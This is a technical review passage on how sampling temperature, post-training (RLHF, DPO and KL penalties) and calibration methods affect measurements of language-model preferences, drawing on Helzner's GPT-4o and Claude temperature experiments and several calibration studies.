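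Standardising can also magnify noise, because if a model gives nearly the same score to every outcome, its scores are divided by a tiny spread. Gemini answered exactly zero to 96% of the exchange-rate questions, so its standardised profile on that instrument depends on very few answers. This probably doesn't explain the main result, because the share that depends on the instrument stayed between 81% and 93% when Hung removed any one instrument. A more serious limitation is that the analysis covers only five of the eight models, because Claude, Llama and Hermes (which is built on Llama's weights) gave too many unusable answers.

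The 87.6% is also an average over outcomes whose results varied widely. The coefficient across the five instruments was 0.894 for whether a model would rather keep or lose human oversight, which is high enough to support comparisons between models. The estimated coefficient was zero for four outcomes, including deletion of the model's weights and the ability to leave a distressing conversation. Jee and Shaw found a similar contrast with films. Rankings from three ways of asking which film a model prefers correlated with each other at about 0.85, but they correlated at only about 0.3 with rankings from asking which film it would recommend to a general audience.

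## The same temperature setting in GPT-4o and Claude

Mazeika et al. and Reusens et al. varied the temperature only to check that their main results held. Helzner studied the effect of temperature itself, running OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at five settings each and estimating how sharply their choices followed expected utility at each one. In GPT-4o the sharpness fell as the temperature rose, while Claude showed no clear trend. The experiment was too imprecise to show that temperature affects the two models differently, and Anthropic's interface doesn't allow the temperatures at which GPT-4o changed most.

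### Insurance claims and urns

Helzner measures sharpness with his sensitivity parameter, α, which corresponds to the effective scale κ/T. The log-odds of choosing one option over another are α times the difference in their expected utilities, which he measures on a scale from 0 to 1.

In the insurance task, the model chooses which of two to four claims to forward for investigation. Neither, one or both of two investigators may then agree that the claim deserved it. In the other task, the model chooses among urn gambles that pay between $0 and $3, depending on the colour of the ball drawn. Eight of the 30 gambles give the number of balls of every colour, twelve give only limits for some colours, and ten give the number for a single colour. Daniel Ellsberg made urns with unknown contents famous in 1961 as a test of how people treat uncertainty.

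The model first writes a short assessment of each claim or gamble, then sees the assessments together and picks one based on them rather than directly from the original descriptions. Helzner's blog post *What the GPT-4o Temperature Result Showed* (2026) gives an example with four claims: a sports injury, a burst pipe whose photos look inconsistent, a $60,000 theft with no forced entry and broken cameras, and hail damage to a car. At temperature zero, GPT-4o forwarded the theft claim in all three orders.

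Each task has 100 menus, each shown to the model in three orders, which gives 300 choices at each temperature. An embedding model converted each assessment into a list of numbers, which Helzner shortened to 32 numbers. The fit uses these to infer the probability the model assigns to each consequence. Because each assessment has 32 numbers and there are only 30 items, the fit can give each item almost any expected utility, limited only by the prior.

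OpenAI's interface accepts temperatures from 0 to 2, and Anthropic's from 0 to 1. Helzner therefore ran GPT-4o at 0, 0.3, 0.7, 1 and 1.5, and Claude at 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

### Four slopes

Helzner estimated α separately at each of five temperatures, then fitted a straight line to the estimates. A slope of −20 means that α falls by 20 when the temperature rises by 1.

| Model and task | Slope of α | 90% credible interval | Probability that the slope is negative |
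|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insurance | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, urns | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insurance | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, urns | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 | 0.77 |

(The blog post gives −31 and −3.6 for the insurance slopes. An error in the formula had inflated them by a quarter, and the July paper corrects it.)

The decline in GPT-4o is well supported over its full range, and it persisted when Helzner refitted the data with three other priors on α. He became more cautious about interpreting the contrast with Claude. The June post *Factorial Synthesis* (2026) describes a dominant effect of the model, but the July paper calls the pattern only suggestive because both Claude results are inconclusive.

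### How large an effect the experiment could detect

For Claude on insurance, the standard deviation of the estimated slope is 22.1. Helzner counts a decline as detected when the probability of a negative slope reaches 95%, which requires a decline of about 1.645 × 22.1, or 36, per unit of temperature. Two other methods of calculating this minimum detectable effect gave 34.7 and 36.0. Claude's α averaged 67.5 on this task, so it would have had to fall from about 85 to 50 between temperatures 0 and 1 for a decline to be detected. GPT-4o's slope on the same task was −24.6, so the experiment would probably have missed a decline of that size in Claude.

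Even a true slope of −36 would go undetected about half the time, because random error would leave the estimate short of the threshold. Researchers usually ask for an 80% chance of detection, which would take a slope of about 55 in magnitude. The intervals may also be too narrow, because the fit treats choices from the three orders of a menu as independent. At low temperatures a model often picks the same option in all three, so 300 choices carry less information than 300 independent ones would.

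Claude's temperature limit contributes to the imprecision. Even if each α were equally precise, Claude's narrower temperature range would make the error in its slope about 1.4 times as large as GPT-4o's.

On the urns, almost all the evidence of a decline in GPT-4o comes from T = 1.5, the one setting above Claude's maximum. *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* (2026), Helzner's detailed report on this part of the experiment, repeats the calculation without the data from that setting. The probability that GPT-4o's slope is negative drops from 0.984 to 0.774, almost the same as Claude's 0.766. The report still describes the relationship as strong, which seems wrong because the slope, after the same correction as in the July paper, is about −25, with an interval from −83 to 28.

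If both slopes have roughly normal distributions, the probability that GPT-4o's is steeper than Claude's on the urns is about 0.79 with all the data, but only 0.60 when the data for both models stop at T = 1. The contrast is a little more robust on insurance, where Helzner puts this probability at 0.82 with or without the highest setting.

Claude's α fell about as much as GPT-4o's between T = 0 and T = 1, so these values don't suggest that Claude ignores temperature. GPT-4o's median α on the urns fell by 24%, from 110 to 84. Claude's fell by 22% on the urns, from 85 to 66, and by 23% on insurance, from 71 to 55. The close agreement is partly luck, since Claude's estimates rise and fall between those two temperatures. On insurance, for example, they are 53 at T = 0.2 and 73 at T = 0.5.

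### Comparing GPT-4o with the 1/T law

If a choice is a single softmax draw from fixed logits, its log-odds are proportional to 1/T, so α should also be proportional to 1/T. The table compares this prediction with GPT-4o's results on the urns. The last two columns are calculated from Helzner's medians and are not results from his paper.

| T | Median α | 90% interval | 1/T law, matched at T = 1 | With leftover variation, matched at T = 0 and T = 1 |
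|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 74 to 167 | Infinite | 110 |
| 0.3 | 107 | 73 to 164 | 280 | 107 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 65 to 155 | 120 | 95 |
| 1 | 84 | 57 to 126 | 84 | 84 |
| 1.5 | 52 | 36 to 80 | 56 | 68 |

From T = 1 to T = 1.5, α falls by 38%, close to the 33% that the law predicts. Below T = 1 the law fails badly. It predicts that α more than triples as T falls from 1 to 0.3, but the estimate rises by only about a quarter. The estimates at 0 and 0.3 are nearly the same.

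As in the hotel study, variation that the fitted utilities don't explain can account for the flat part of the curve. The approximation used there makes α proportional to 1/√(T² + c²s²), where s is the size of this unexplained variation. It matches the medians at T = 0 and T = 1 if s is about 2 logits. This estimate is rough because the approximation is for choices between two options, and Helzner's menus have up to four.

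Because the fit can give each gamble its own expected utility, most of the leftover variation must come from effects that differ between menus. GPT-4o may value a gamble differently depending on the others on the menu, or favour a position in the list. The prior may also pull some gambles' expected utilities away from the values that best explain the choices.

At T = 1.5 the formula gives 68 and the estimate is 52, but the estimate's interval includes 68. If the extra fall is real, the written assessments could be the cause. GPT-4o used the same temperature to write them and to choose, and at T = 1.5 they may have become harder to compare. Helzner notes that his design cannot separate the effect of temperature on the assessments from its effect on the choice.

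Temperature zero is not perfectly deterministic in practice either. *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* defines background temperature as the effective temperature that a provider's computing environment produces when the user requests zero. For this alone to hold α at 110, GPT-4o's background temperature would have to be 84/110, or about 0.76, which seems far too high. In *Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy by a Leading Language Model*, GPT-4o diagnosed the same emergency cases 250 times at each setting, naming three possible diagnoses each time. Its answers were much more repeatable at temperature zero, with an average of 4.5 different diagnoses compared with 26.25 at temperature 1.

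The prior on α also pulls the highest estimates down. For the urns, the prior has a median of 33 and puts 90% of its weight between about 10 and 124, so the estimate of 110 at temperature zero is near the upper end. Helzner chose this prior so that simulated models would pick the best option about 76% of the time, which he considered plausible. The data still influence the estimate more than the prior does, since the uncertainty in log α shrinks from 0.75 before the data to about 0.25 afterwards. If the prior and posterior are both treated as normal on the log scale, the estimate without the prior would be about 128, so the prior explains some of the flattening but not most of it.

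The choices determine only the product of α and the differences in expected utility. Helzner re-estimates the expected utilities at every temperature, so the fit can represent less consistent choices as either a lower α or smaller differences in expected utility between the gambles. The priors influence how the fit divides the change between the two. A fairer test of the 1/T law would compare the fitted log-odds between particular gambles at different temperatures.

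Repeating one close choice many times would be even simpler. If a model picks an option 73% of the time at T = 1, it should pick it 88% of the time at T = 0.5. With 200 answers at each setting, the expected difference in log-odds would be almost four times its standard error. Those 400 calls would be a clearer test of whether Claude follows the law than the 1,500 choices in each task, because leftover variation between menus cannot affect a single menu. The answer has to be a single token, and the prompt, including any assessments, must be the same in every call.

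Earlier work also found small effects at low temperatures. Renze's *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* found no statistically significant change in nine models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions between temperatures 0 and 1. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) found very little variation in estimates of strategic reasoning between 0.25 and 0.75. But in the diagnosis experiment, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 100% at temperature 0 to 89.4% at temperature 1, and to 70.4% for one disease. These results are compatible because, under softmax, temperature has a large effect only when the leading answers have similar logits. If the best answer leads by 5 logits, the model chooses it over the runner-up 99.3% of the time at T = 1.

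### Equal settings do not mean equal noise

Using the same temperature setting across models makes an experiment easier to repeat, but it does not make the models' choices equally noisy, because the scale factor κ differs between models. In the portfolio study, it differed by as much as 38-fold.

On the urns at T = 1, the median α is 84 for GPT-4o and 66 for Claude. The intervals overlap too much to establish a difference. Even a precise difference would not show that GPT-4o puts more weight on expected utility, because by the 1/T law its α would also be 66 at T = 1.27. Running both models at T = 0 does not solve the problem, because leftover variation then sets the scale, as it did in the hotel study.

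The size of α also depends on the options in the experiment. Under the prior in Helzner's model, the best and worst options on a typical menu differ in expected utility by 0.18 to 0.20 on insurance, but by only 0.10 to 0.12 on the urns. With differences of 0.19 and 0.11, an α of 50 gives log-odds of 9.5 on insurance and 5.5 on the urns. Log-odds of 9.5 on the urns would require an α of about 86. For this reason, Helzner does not treat the steeper slope on the urns as a larger effect than the one on insurance.

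Studies of other tasks have also found that models respond differently to the same temperature settings. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) compared random numbers generated by six models at different temperatures. Temperature affected Gemini 2.0 the most, though the models generally kept repeating a few numbers even at high temperatures. In *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025), raising the temperature reduced the consistency of repeated answers more in the Claude models and Mistral Large than in the others. This makes it less likely that Claude models are generally insensitive to temperature, but it doesn't contradict Helzner's results, because consistency and α measure different things.

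Helzner mentions three possible causes of such differences: providers may implement temperature differently, the models' post-training differs, and randomness may affect different stages of the task. His data include choices but not logits, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Newer models may not accept the setting

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and as of 2026 there seems to be no published replication of Helzner's experiment on newer models. An exact replication is impossible with many models that reason before answering, because they have no temperature setting. OpenAI's o1 already lacked one when *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* collected its data in October 2024.

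Some providers reject a temperature setting, while others accept it and ignore it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study in which language models took a graduate economics exam, requested temperature zero on every call. It found that OpenAI's interface returns an error when a user sets the temperature of a reasoning model, but the same request succeeds through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. According to DeepSeek's documentation, its reasoning model accepts the setting, but the setting has no effect. A study can therefore report that it ran every model at temperature zero when some of them sampled at a temperature chosen by the provider.

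Researchers can still vary other settings. *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a LessWrong post, describes an experiment in which GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two other models, each run at its lowest and highest reasoning settings, chose between gambles and priced them. A reasoning setting does not divide the logits by a known number, so no equivalent of the 1/T law predicts how it should change α.

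## How post-training changes the sharpness of answers

Helzner lists post-training as one possible reason GPT-4o and Claude might respond differently to temperature. Post-training, which works partly by rewarding answers that people or automatic checks rate highly, usually makes a model's answers much sharper. In one common form of post-training, the size of a logit gap depends on a penalty weight that the developer chooses for other reasons. Quiz questions cannot provide a unit of utility, so measuring the excess sharpness on them and dividing it out of the preferences does not solve the problem.

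### GPT-4 before and after

The best-known comparison comes from OpenAI (2023), in *GPT-4 Technical Report*. OpenAI tested GPT-4 before and after post-training on a subset of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. It recorded the probability the model gave to each of the options A to D, sorted these probabilities into bins, and checked how many of the options in each bin were correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the result:

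ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of probabilities in bin m, N is the total number, and confidence_m is the average probability in the bin. The error rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it, so the average gap grew from less than one percentage point to about seven.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers with a high predicted reward. The RLHF models looked very badly calibrated, but dividing their logits by 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations.

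One temperature can correct all three only if training stretched the logit gaps by a similar factor in each. Stretching of this kind is the simplest distortion because it preserves orderings and trade-off ratios. But Kadavath and colleagues describe the test as a quick experiment and warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature can undo.

### What newer models show

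The pattern has persisted. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six open-weight models on MMLU. They ran the post-trained versions with and without the chat template, the formatting that separates a user's messages from the assistant's replies. The table shows the results with the template.

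| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained | Accuracy, post-trained | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.167 | 69% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.109 | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.242 | 73% | 97% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.137 | 83% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.421 | 58% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.245 | 74% | 99% |

Most of the increase in error comes from post-training, not from the template. The average error is 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the post-trained models without the template and 0.22 with it.

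The last column is a calculation from the two before it. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence is its accuracy plus its calibration error. (This assumes that the error refers to the chosen answer only. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe it as covering all four options, but a model with 58% accuracy could not then reach an error of 0.42. The errors are therefore not comparable with GPT-4's.)

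On this calculation, the two models in each family are about equally sharp, and the larger one has a smaller calibration error mainly because it is right more often. Llama 3.1 70B is a little more confident than the 8B model, though its calibration error is a third lower. So ranking models by calibration error does not rank them by sharpness. Three families are too few to prove anything, but the pattern would make sense if a developer's training recipe sets the sharpness and model size mostly affects accuracy.

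A model's sharpness also changes with how the question is framed. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked each model whether a proposed answer to a question was correct and recorded the probability of the token "true". That probability was 16 percentage points higher on average when the answer was presented as the model's own earlier reply instead of in the user's message, with increases ranging from 7 points in Qwen3 30B to 31 points in Gemma 3 4B.

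Some evidence on opinion questions comes from the few commercial models whose providers reveal log-probabilities. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (*Speak vs. Know*, 2026) asked six post-trained models to answer survey questions as a member of a given group, such as Democrats or people from a particular country. They measured sharpness by normalised entropy, which is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all options are equally likely. The average was 0.75 for the real groups' answers and 0.32 for the models' answer tokens.

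The models' entropies differed a lot, with GPT-4.1 at about 0.09 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash at about 0.50. With two options, these values correspond to splits of roughly 99 to 1 and 89 to 11, while the human figure corresponds to 78 to 22. The survey's human figure can serve as a standard only because the models were predicting other people's answers.

### Models that stay calibrated

Post-training harms calibration in some models but not all. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 evaluations of models from four families on open-ended questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question at T = 1, grouped the answers by meaning, and used the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. Many post-trained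 models were poorly calibrated, and typically overconfident.

They also compared the base version of Mistral 7B with two later versions. The first had gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. The second had gone through the same fine-tuning and then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

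Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to the training loss. Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning both minimise cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the text that came next. Suppose a model gives 70% to its preferred answer on a set of two-option questions and is right 60% of the time. Its average loss is 0.696. If it lowered its confidence to 60%, the loss would fall to 0.673, so training that makes easy improvements should make this one. They prove that perfect calibration is equivalent to having no such improvements left to make, but the claim that pre-training makes them rests partly on experiments.

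A reward for correct answers creates the opposite incentive. If the model gives its preferred answer with probability q, its expected score on these questions is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which is highest when q is 1. Developers can change this by rewarding calibrated confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares several rewards on small models, including Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct. Rewarding only correctness produced the most overconfidence, while rewards based on the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between confidence and outcome, left the models well calibrated.

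### How the KL penalty sets the logit gap

In RLHF, the developer usually subtracts a penalty from the reward to keep the model close to a reference model, which is normally the model as it was before this stage. Training then maximises

Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β_KL Σ_y π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, and π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities of y under the trained model and the reference model. The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. The weight β_KL, which is unrelated to the risk aversion β of the portfolio study, sets how heavily the developer penalizes divergence.

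To find the optimum, define a new distribution π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β_KL) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting it into the objective gives

β_KL log Z − β_KL Σ_y π(y) log [π(y) / π*(y)]

The first term does not depend on π. The second is a penalty for diverging from π*, so the best possible model is π* itself. Taking the log-odds of two answers removes Z:

log [π*(A) / π*(B)] = log [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] + (r_A − r_B) / β_KL

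At T = 1, the new logit gap is therefore the reference gap plus the reward gap divided by β_KL. The table shows this calculation for three pairs of options.

| Reference gap | Reward gap | New gap at β_KL = 0.5 | New gap at β_KL = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| −3 | 1 | −1 | 7 |

In the first row, the reference model picks A 62% of the time. Training raises this to 92% with the larger penalty and to 99.997% with the smaller one. Both models were trained with the same reward, so the fourfold difference between their logit gaps can't show that the second has a stronger underlying preference for A.

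Changing β_KL differs slightly from changing the temperature, because β_KL divides only the reward. A temperature of 4.2 would reduce the gap of 10.5 to 2.5, but it would reduce the 5.5 in the second row to 1.3 instead of 1.5. In the third row, the direction also depends on β_KL, because the reward outweighs the reference model when the penalty is weak. Orderings and trade-off ratios are therefore reliable only when β_KL is small enough for the reward to dominate in every pair. Reducing β_KL further then has almost exactly the same effect as increasing κ.

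The unit of the reward gap is also doubtful. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that the usual reward model is a Bradley-Terry model of the raters' choices. If it fits perfectly, the reward gap is the log-odds that a rater prefers A, so a gap of 1 means that 73% of raters prefer A. If the reference model is indifferent and β_KL is 0.1, an 80% majority for A among raters becomes a 99.9999% probability of A. The paper reports that developers typically set β_KL between 0.01 and 0.1.

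A modest majority among raters can thus produce a huge logit gap, and the size of that majority may reflect how carefully the raters worked. In the comparison data that Slocum and colleagues used for their chat experiments, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of this was probably random error. These majorities, like the votes in Mazeika and colleagues' simulated citizens' assembly, do not measure how strongly anyone felt.

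### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes a perfectly optimised model, but developers stop training well before that point. Slocum and colleagues, for example, trained for 5,000 steps in one experiment and for a single pass through the data in another. A model stopped early has usually moved only part of the way from the reference gap to the optimum.

Training data can also make the gap too large. DPO has the same optimum as RLHF if the data show what share of raters prefers each answer. But if only one person has rated a pair, the observed share is 100%, and the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap grows. The gap stops growing only because training is limited or other pairs influence it. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty also has no finite optimum, for the same reason that the expected quiz score kept rising with q.

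Developers often apply several stages of post-training, each using the previous stage's model as its reference. At the optimum, each stage adds its own reward gap, divided by its own penalty weight β_KL, to the logit gap between two answers. Someone who knows only one stage's β_KL therefore can't recover the rewards from the final logits.

For preference research, the biggest departure from the formula is probably that the reward applies to whole responses to users' requests. Few training prompts will ask the model to choose between library hours and books by answering with a single letter, so the logit gap on such a prompt depends on how the training generalises, which the formula doesn't cover. In the portfolio study, for example, Llama 3.1 8B still chose almost evenly after post-training. The formula explains why the scale can be arbitrary, but it can't predict κ for a released model.

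### Separate weights for diversity and for the reference

The KL penalty combines two quantities:

−β_KL × KL(π, π_ref) = β_KL × H(π) − β_KL × H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is the entropy of the trained model's answers, which is higher when they are more varied. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, which is higher when the trained model gives answers that the reference model considers unlikely. Slocum and colleagues replace the first β_KL with a separate weight α, so that a developer can ask for more varied answers without also tying the model more closely to the reference. Despite the title of their paper, they call the method Soft Preference Learning. The optimal logit gap becomes

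(β_KL × reference gap + reward gap) / α

With a reference gap of 0.5, a reward gap of 1 and a β_KL of 0.1, the model's logit gap is 10.5 when α is also 0.1, as in ordinary RLHF. It falls to 5.25 when α is 0.2 and to 1.05 when α is 1. When α is 1, the model picks A 74% of the time, close to the 73% of raters who prefer it.

The ratio α/β_KL acts as a temperature on whole responses, which Slocum and colleagues call the global temperature. Ordinary temperature acts on each token separately, which is riskier in long texts. If raising the ordinary temperature increases the chance of a nonsensical token from 0.1% to 1%, the chance that a 100-token response contains at least one rises from 10% to 63%. A global temperature also preserves the order of whole responses from most to least likely, which ordinary temperature can change.

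Slocum and colleagues tested this on chat responses from a version of Mistral 7B. They trained models at global temperatures from 1 to 11 and compared them with a DPO model sampled at ordinary temperatures from 1 to 1.5. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off on all nine combinations of three quality measures and three diversity measures. It did better on six of the nine when DPO used sampling rules that exclude unlikely tokens. At a temperature of 1.4, the DPO model's short stories about a doctor contained strings of non-words.

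They also sampled 128 solutions per mathematics problem. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest grade-school problems, Soft Preference Learning solved 10% more than DPO and 4% more than DPO at a higher temperature, because its attempts were more varied.

Slocum and colleagues measured calibration using the probabilities models gave to the letters A to D on MMLU and TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. DPO made calibration significantly worse than in the starting model. As they raised the global temperature used in training, calibration error fell below the starting model's, while accuracy stayed similar to DPO's. Models with a global temperature slightly above 1 were more accurate and better calibrated than the DPO model.

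For single-letter answers, the whole response is one token, so the global and ordinary temperatures coincide. At the optimum, training with α/β_KL = 2 has the same effect on a forced choice as sampling the DPO model at T = 2. The calibration experiment compares the new models with DPO and the starting model, but not with DPO at a higher temperature, so it doesn't show that the new training works better than raising the temperature. Slocum and colleagues say that ordinary temperature works well for multiple-choice answers. For measuring preferences, their method mainly shows how freely a developer can choose the scale. Raising the global temperature from 1 to 11 would divide every logit gap by 11 without any change in what the raters wanted.

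### Correcting preferences with a quiz

Since factual questions reveal overconfidence, a researcher might use them to put several models on a common scale. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) distinguishes two uses of temperature. Users mostly adjust it by hand to vary the text, but engineers can also learn it from labelled data to correct calibration. The second use, called temperature scaling, goes back to a 2017 paper on neural networks by Chuan Guo and colleagues. *Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure for language models. The engineer records the model's logits on questions with known answers, then finds the temperature τ that minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability of the correct answer after dividing all logits by τ.

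Suppose a model gives 95% to its chosen answer on every two-option question but is right 70% of the time. Its logit gap is 2.94, and a confidence of 70% corresponds to a gap of 0.85, so τ is 2.94/0.85, or about 3.5. To correct preferences, the researcher would write the quiz in the same format as the preference prompts, with the same chat template and both orders of the options. The researcher would then fit τ for each model and divide that model's preference gaps by it.

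There is a reasonable case for dividing each model's logit gaps by its τ, and the correction takes little compute. The imaginary models Alder and Birch had logit gaps of 2 and 4 for the extra library hour. Suppose Birch's gap is larger because its post-training doubled every logit gap, on factual questions and preferences alike. If τ is 1.5 for Alder, it will be 3 for Birch, and both corrected gaps will be 1.33.

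Kadavath and colleagues offer some support for the assumption that the stretch is general. Besides their three evaluations, they cite earlier work on gender bias in which RLHF models scored much like a basic language model at a lower temperature. This is one of the few hints that the stretch extends beyond questions with a correct answer.

Calibration gives logits a meaning only on the quiz. In a calibrated model, a gap of 2 between two factual answers means that the preferred one is correct 88% of the time. A gap of 2 between the library hour and no change has no such interpretation, and two perfectly calibrated models can have different values of κ. Buchanan and Foster trained three models on portfolio menus with κ values of about 1, 2 and 4. If that training did not affect the models' factual answers, all three would have the same τ, and the correction would preserve the fourfold difference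 in κ.

This unit makes the measured strength of a preference depend on how much the model knows, which is a problem even if every unit is a convention, like setting the coefficient on return to 1. For example, two models might both give 95% to every quiz answer and both have a logit gap of 4 for the library hour. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 70%, their values of τ are 1.3 and 3.5, so their corrected gaps are 3.0 and 1.2. The first model's preference for the extra hour would seem 2.6 times as strong because that model did better on the quiz. The two Gemma models above are close to this case, with nearly equal confidence and accuracies of 58% and 74%.

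The KL formula gives another reason to doubt the correction. With β_KL = 0.1, a factual question with a reference gap of 1 and a reward gap of 0.5 ends with a gap of 6. A preference question with a reference gap of 0.5 and a reward gap of 0.1 ends with a gap of 1.5. If the reference model was calibrated and every quiz question is like the factual one, τ is 6. Dividing the preference gap by 6 gives 0.25, half its value before post-training, so the correction would not even undo the effect of post-training.

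### Does a fitted temperature carry over?

Most of the evidence suggests that the right temperature differs between sets of questions, even when every question has a correct answer. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) reports that classifiers become calibrated on every domain when each domain gets its own temperature. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes refitting the temperature for every model and every new dataset as necessary for reliable use.

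Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, predict a separate temperature for every token because RLHF shifts calibration by varying amounts. They report improvements of 10% to 50% over earlier methods. If a model needs a different temperature for each token, a quiz cannot measure its excess sharpness as a single number. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) adds that models fine-tuned further for performance enter a "non-calibratable" regime, and it changes the training loss for these models instead. Kadavath and colleagues feared a similar effect from more intensive training.

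The results in *Thermometer* are more encouraging. Shen, Das and colleagues train a small network on several tasks to predict the best temperature for a new task. The network takes the model's internal representation of each prompt as input, and its predictions are averaged to set one temperature for the whole task. They report better calibration on unfamiliar tasks, and a network trained on a small Llama 2 model also improved calibration in larger Llama 2 models. In their experiments, one temperature per dataset worked better than one per question, which is in tension with Xie and colleagues' approach.

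Because this network needs no answer key, a researcher could run it on prompts about the library and get a temperature. That temperature would predict how overconfident the model would be if those prompts had correct answers. They don't, so the researcher couldn't check the prediction.

Liu and colleagues ran the closest thing to a test on opinions, applying temperatures from 0 to 2 to the answer probabilities of Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4.1 on an American opinion survey. They measured the distance from respondents' answers as the share of probability that would have to move between options for the two distributions to match. Their results imply an average distance of 61% at T = 0, 54% at T = 1 and 47% at T = 2. Raising the temperature reduced the distance, and the best value may lie above 2, the maximum most providers allow. But the distance was still large at T = 2, and they did not test whether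 a temperature fitted on factual questions would work as well.

Researchers could test whether post-training stretches logit gaps equally for facts and preferences. The six models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used all have public base and post-trained versions. For each model, researchers could record both versions' logit gaps on a quiz and on a set of preference prompts, present the options in both orders to cancel position bias, and regress the post-trained gaps on the base gaps. If the slope were about 2.5 on both sets, a quiz would give a fair estimate of how much post-training had stretched that model's preferences. Dividing by the slope would still leave each model with the κ it had before post-training, and base models don't share a unit of utility either.

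## Answer-token probabilities against written answers

OpenAI measured GPT-4's calibration from the probabilities of the letters A to D, whereas Mazeika and colleagues measured GPT-4o's preferences by counting its answers. If a model replies with a single letter, both methods should give the same result, and log-probabilities take much less compute and are much more precise. The methods can give very different results when the reply tends to begin with another word, as it did in several chat models from 2023. Recent models usually begin with the requested letter, but restrictions on sampling can still make a moderate logit gap look infinite.

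### When the two must agree

Suppose the whole answer is one token, the software samples from the full vocabulary, and the researcher uses the same prompt and temperature for both methods. Each run is then an independent draw from the softmax distribution, so the share of A answers approaches the probability of the token "A" as the number of runs grows. A difference that persists after many runs means at least one of these conditions doesn't hold.

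The number of runs needed can be very large. If the model picks A with probability p, the standard error of a logit gap estimated from n answers is roughly

T / √(n p (1 − p))

The table applies this at T = 1.

| Logit gap | Preferred option wins | Standard error from 100 answers | Answers needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.20 | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 | 510 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.31 | 950 |
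| 4 | 98% | 0.75 | 5,700 |
| 6 | 99.8% | Usually no estimate, because all 100 agree | 41,000 |

With log-probabilities, one pass is enough, or two if the researcher presents both orders.

A researcher who has only samples can get by with fewer of them by choosing the temperature well. For a given gap, the standard error is smallest when T is the gap divided by 2.4, at which point the preferred option wins about 92% of the time. Measuring a gap of 6 then takes about 8,200 answers at T = 2.5, instead of 41,000 at T = 1. However, OpenAI and Anthropic don't allow a temperature of 2.5.

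Ranking probabilities takes far fewer samples than measuring the gaps between them. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that uses only the ranking of token probabilities, and estimates those probabilities for the open model OLMo-7B by sampling. The estimates correlated with the true values at 0.71 with one sample per text, 0.85 with four and 0.92 with sixteen. Sixteen samples are still too few to measure a single large gap, because a token with a probability of 1% will usually not appear.

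### First letters and written answers in 2024

By 2024, many benchmarks scored multiple-choice questions by taking the label with the highest log-probability at the first token of the reply. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, checked whether that label matched the answer the model then wrote. They tested three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and three models from Mistral, all trained for chat or to follow instructions.

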